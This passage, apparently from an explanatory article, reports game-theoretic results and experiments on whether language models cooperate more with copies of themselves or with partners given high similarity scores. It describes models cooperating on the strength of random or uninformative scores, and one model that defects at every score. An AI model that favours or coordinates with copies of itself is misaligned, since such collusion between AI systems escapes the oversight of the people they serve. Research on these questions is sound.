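When b is strictly between 0 and 1, there may be no equilibrium. Kundu and colleagues prove this with a game of three actions arranged in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Both players get 1 if they match; otherwise the winner gets 2 and the loser gets −2. If both players settle on one action, a player who switches to the action that beats it expects 2(1 − b) + b, or 2 − b, which is more than 1 whenever b is below 1. If both choose uniformly at random, each expects 1/3. A player who switches to a single action still expects 1/3 if the other keeps randomising,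 but gets 1 if the other switches too, so switching is better whenever b is above 0. No other mixture is an equilibrium either. The game does have an equilibrium when the players are complete strangers (b = 0) or exact copies (b = 1).

### What the score measures

A shared identity seems to affect how language models play mainly as a sign that the players' choices will match. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that the models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. This fits the idea of a copy weight better than loyalty to one's own kind. However, in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), Long and Teplica found that models changed their contributions in repeated public goods games when told that they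 were playing against their own named model.

Similarity may also help models that receive no score. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), Potter, Eisape and colleagues studied 276 pairings of 23 models. Pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more successfully but produced less novel work. Some of the games rewarded mutual understanding, and the public goods game lasted five rounds, so these results do not show that the models would cooperate in a one-shot dilemma.

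Oesterheld and colleagues assumed that players would receive a trustworthy measure of difference, but did not specify where it would come from. Kundu and colleagues tried to supply one by comparing models' answers on existing tests of knowledge, morals, personality and decision theory. The models responded in almost the same way whichever test the score came from. Gemini and Claude even responded to scores that came from random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored random scores, but when such a score was 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

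The researchers then let five models play one another with similarity scores computed from their real answers. The average payoff would be 1 if all the models defected and 2 if they all cooperated. It was 1.73 when the scores were based on moral questions and 1.02 when they were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge on which the models often disagreed. The average rose to 1.62 when each model instead read the other's exam answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself. The models judged one another to be much more alike, although their answers differed as much as before.

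None of these scores works like the measure in a difference game, where a designer who makes a policy defect more also makes it look more different and so loses some of the partner's cooperation. A score from moral questions stays the same if a model becomes more willing to defect. It is closer to a tag, a visible label that a player can carry whatever its policy. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when players see only such labels, both always defect in every Nash equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.4 mini shows the risk of trusting such a score. Its answers on most of the tests gave it high similarity scores with the other models, yet it defected at every score, so a model that cooperated with it would get nothing.
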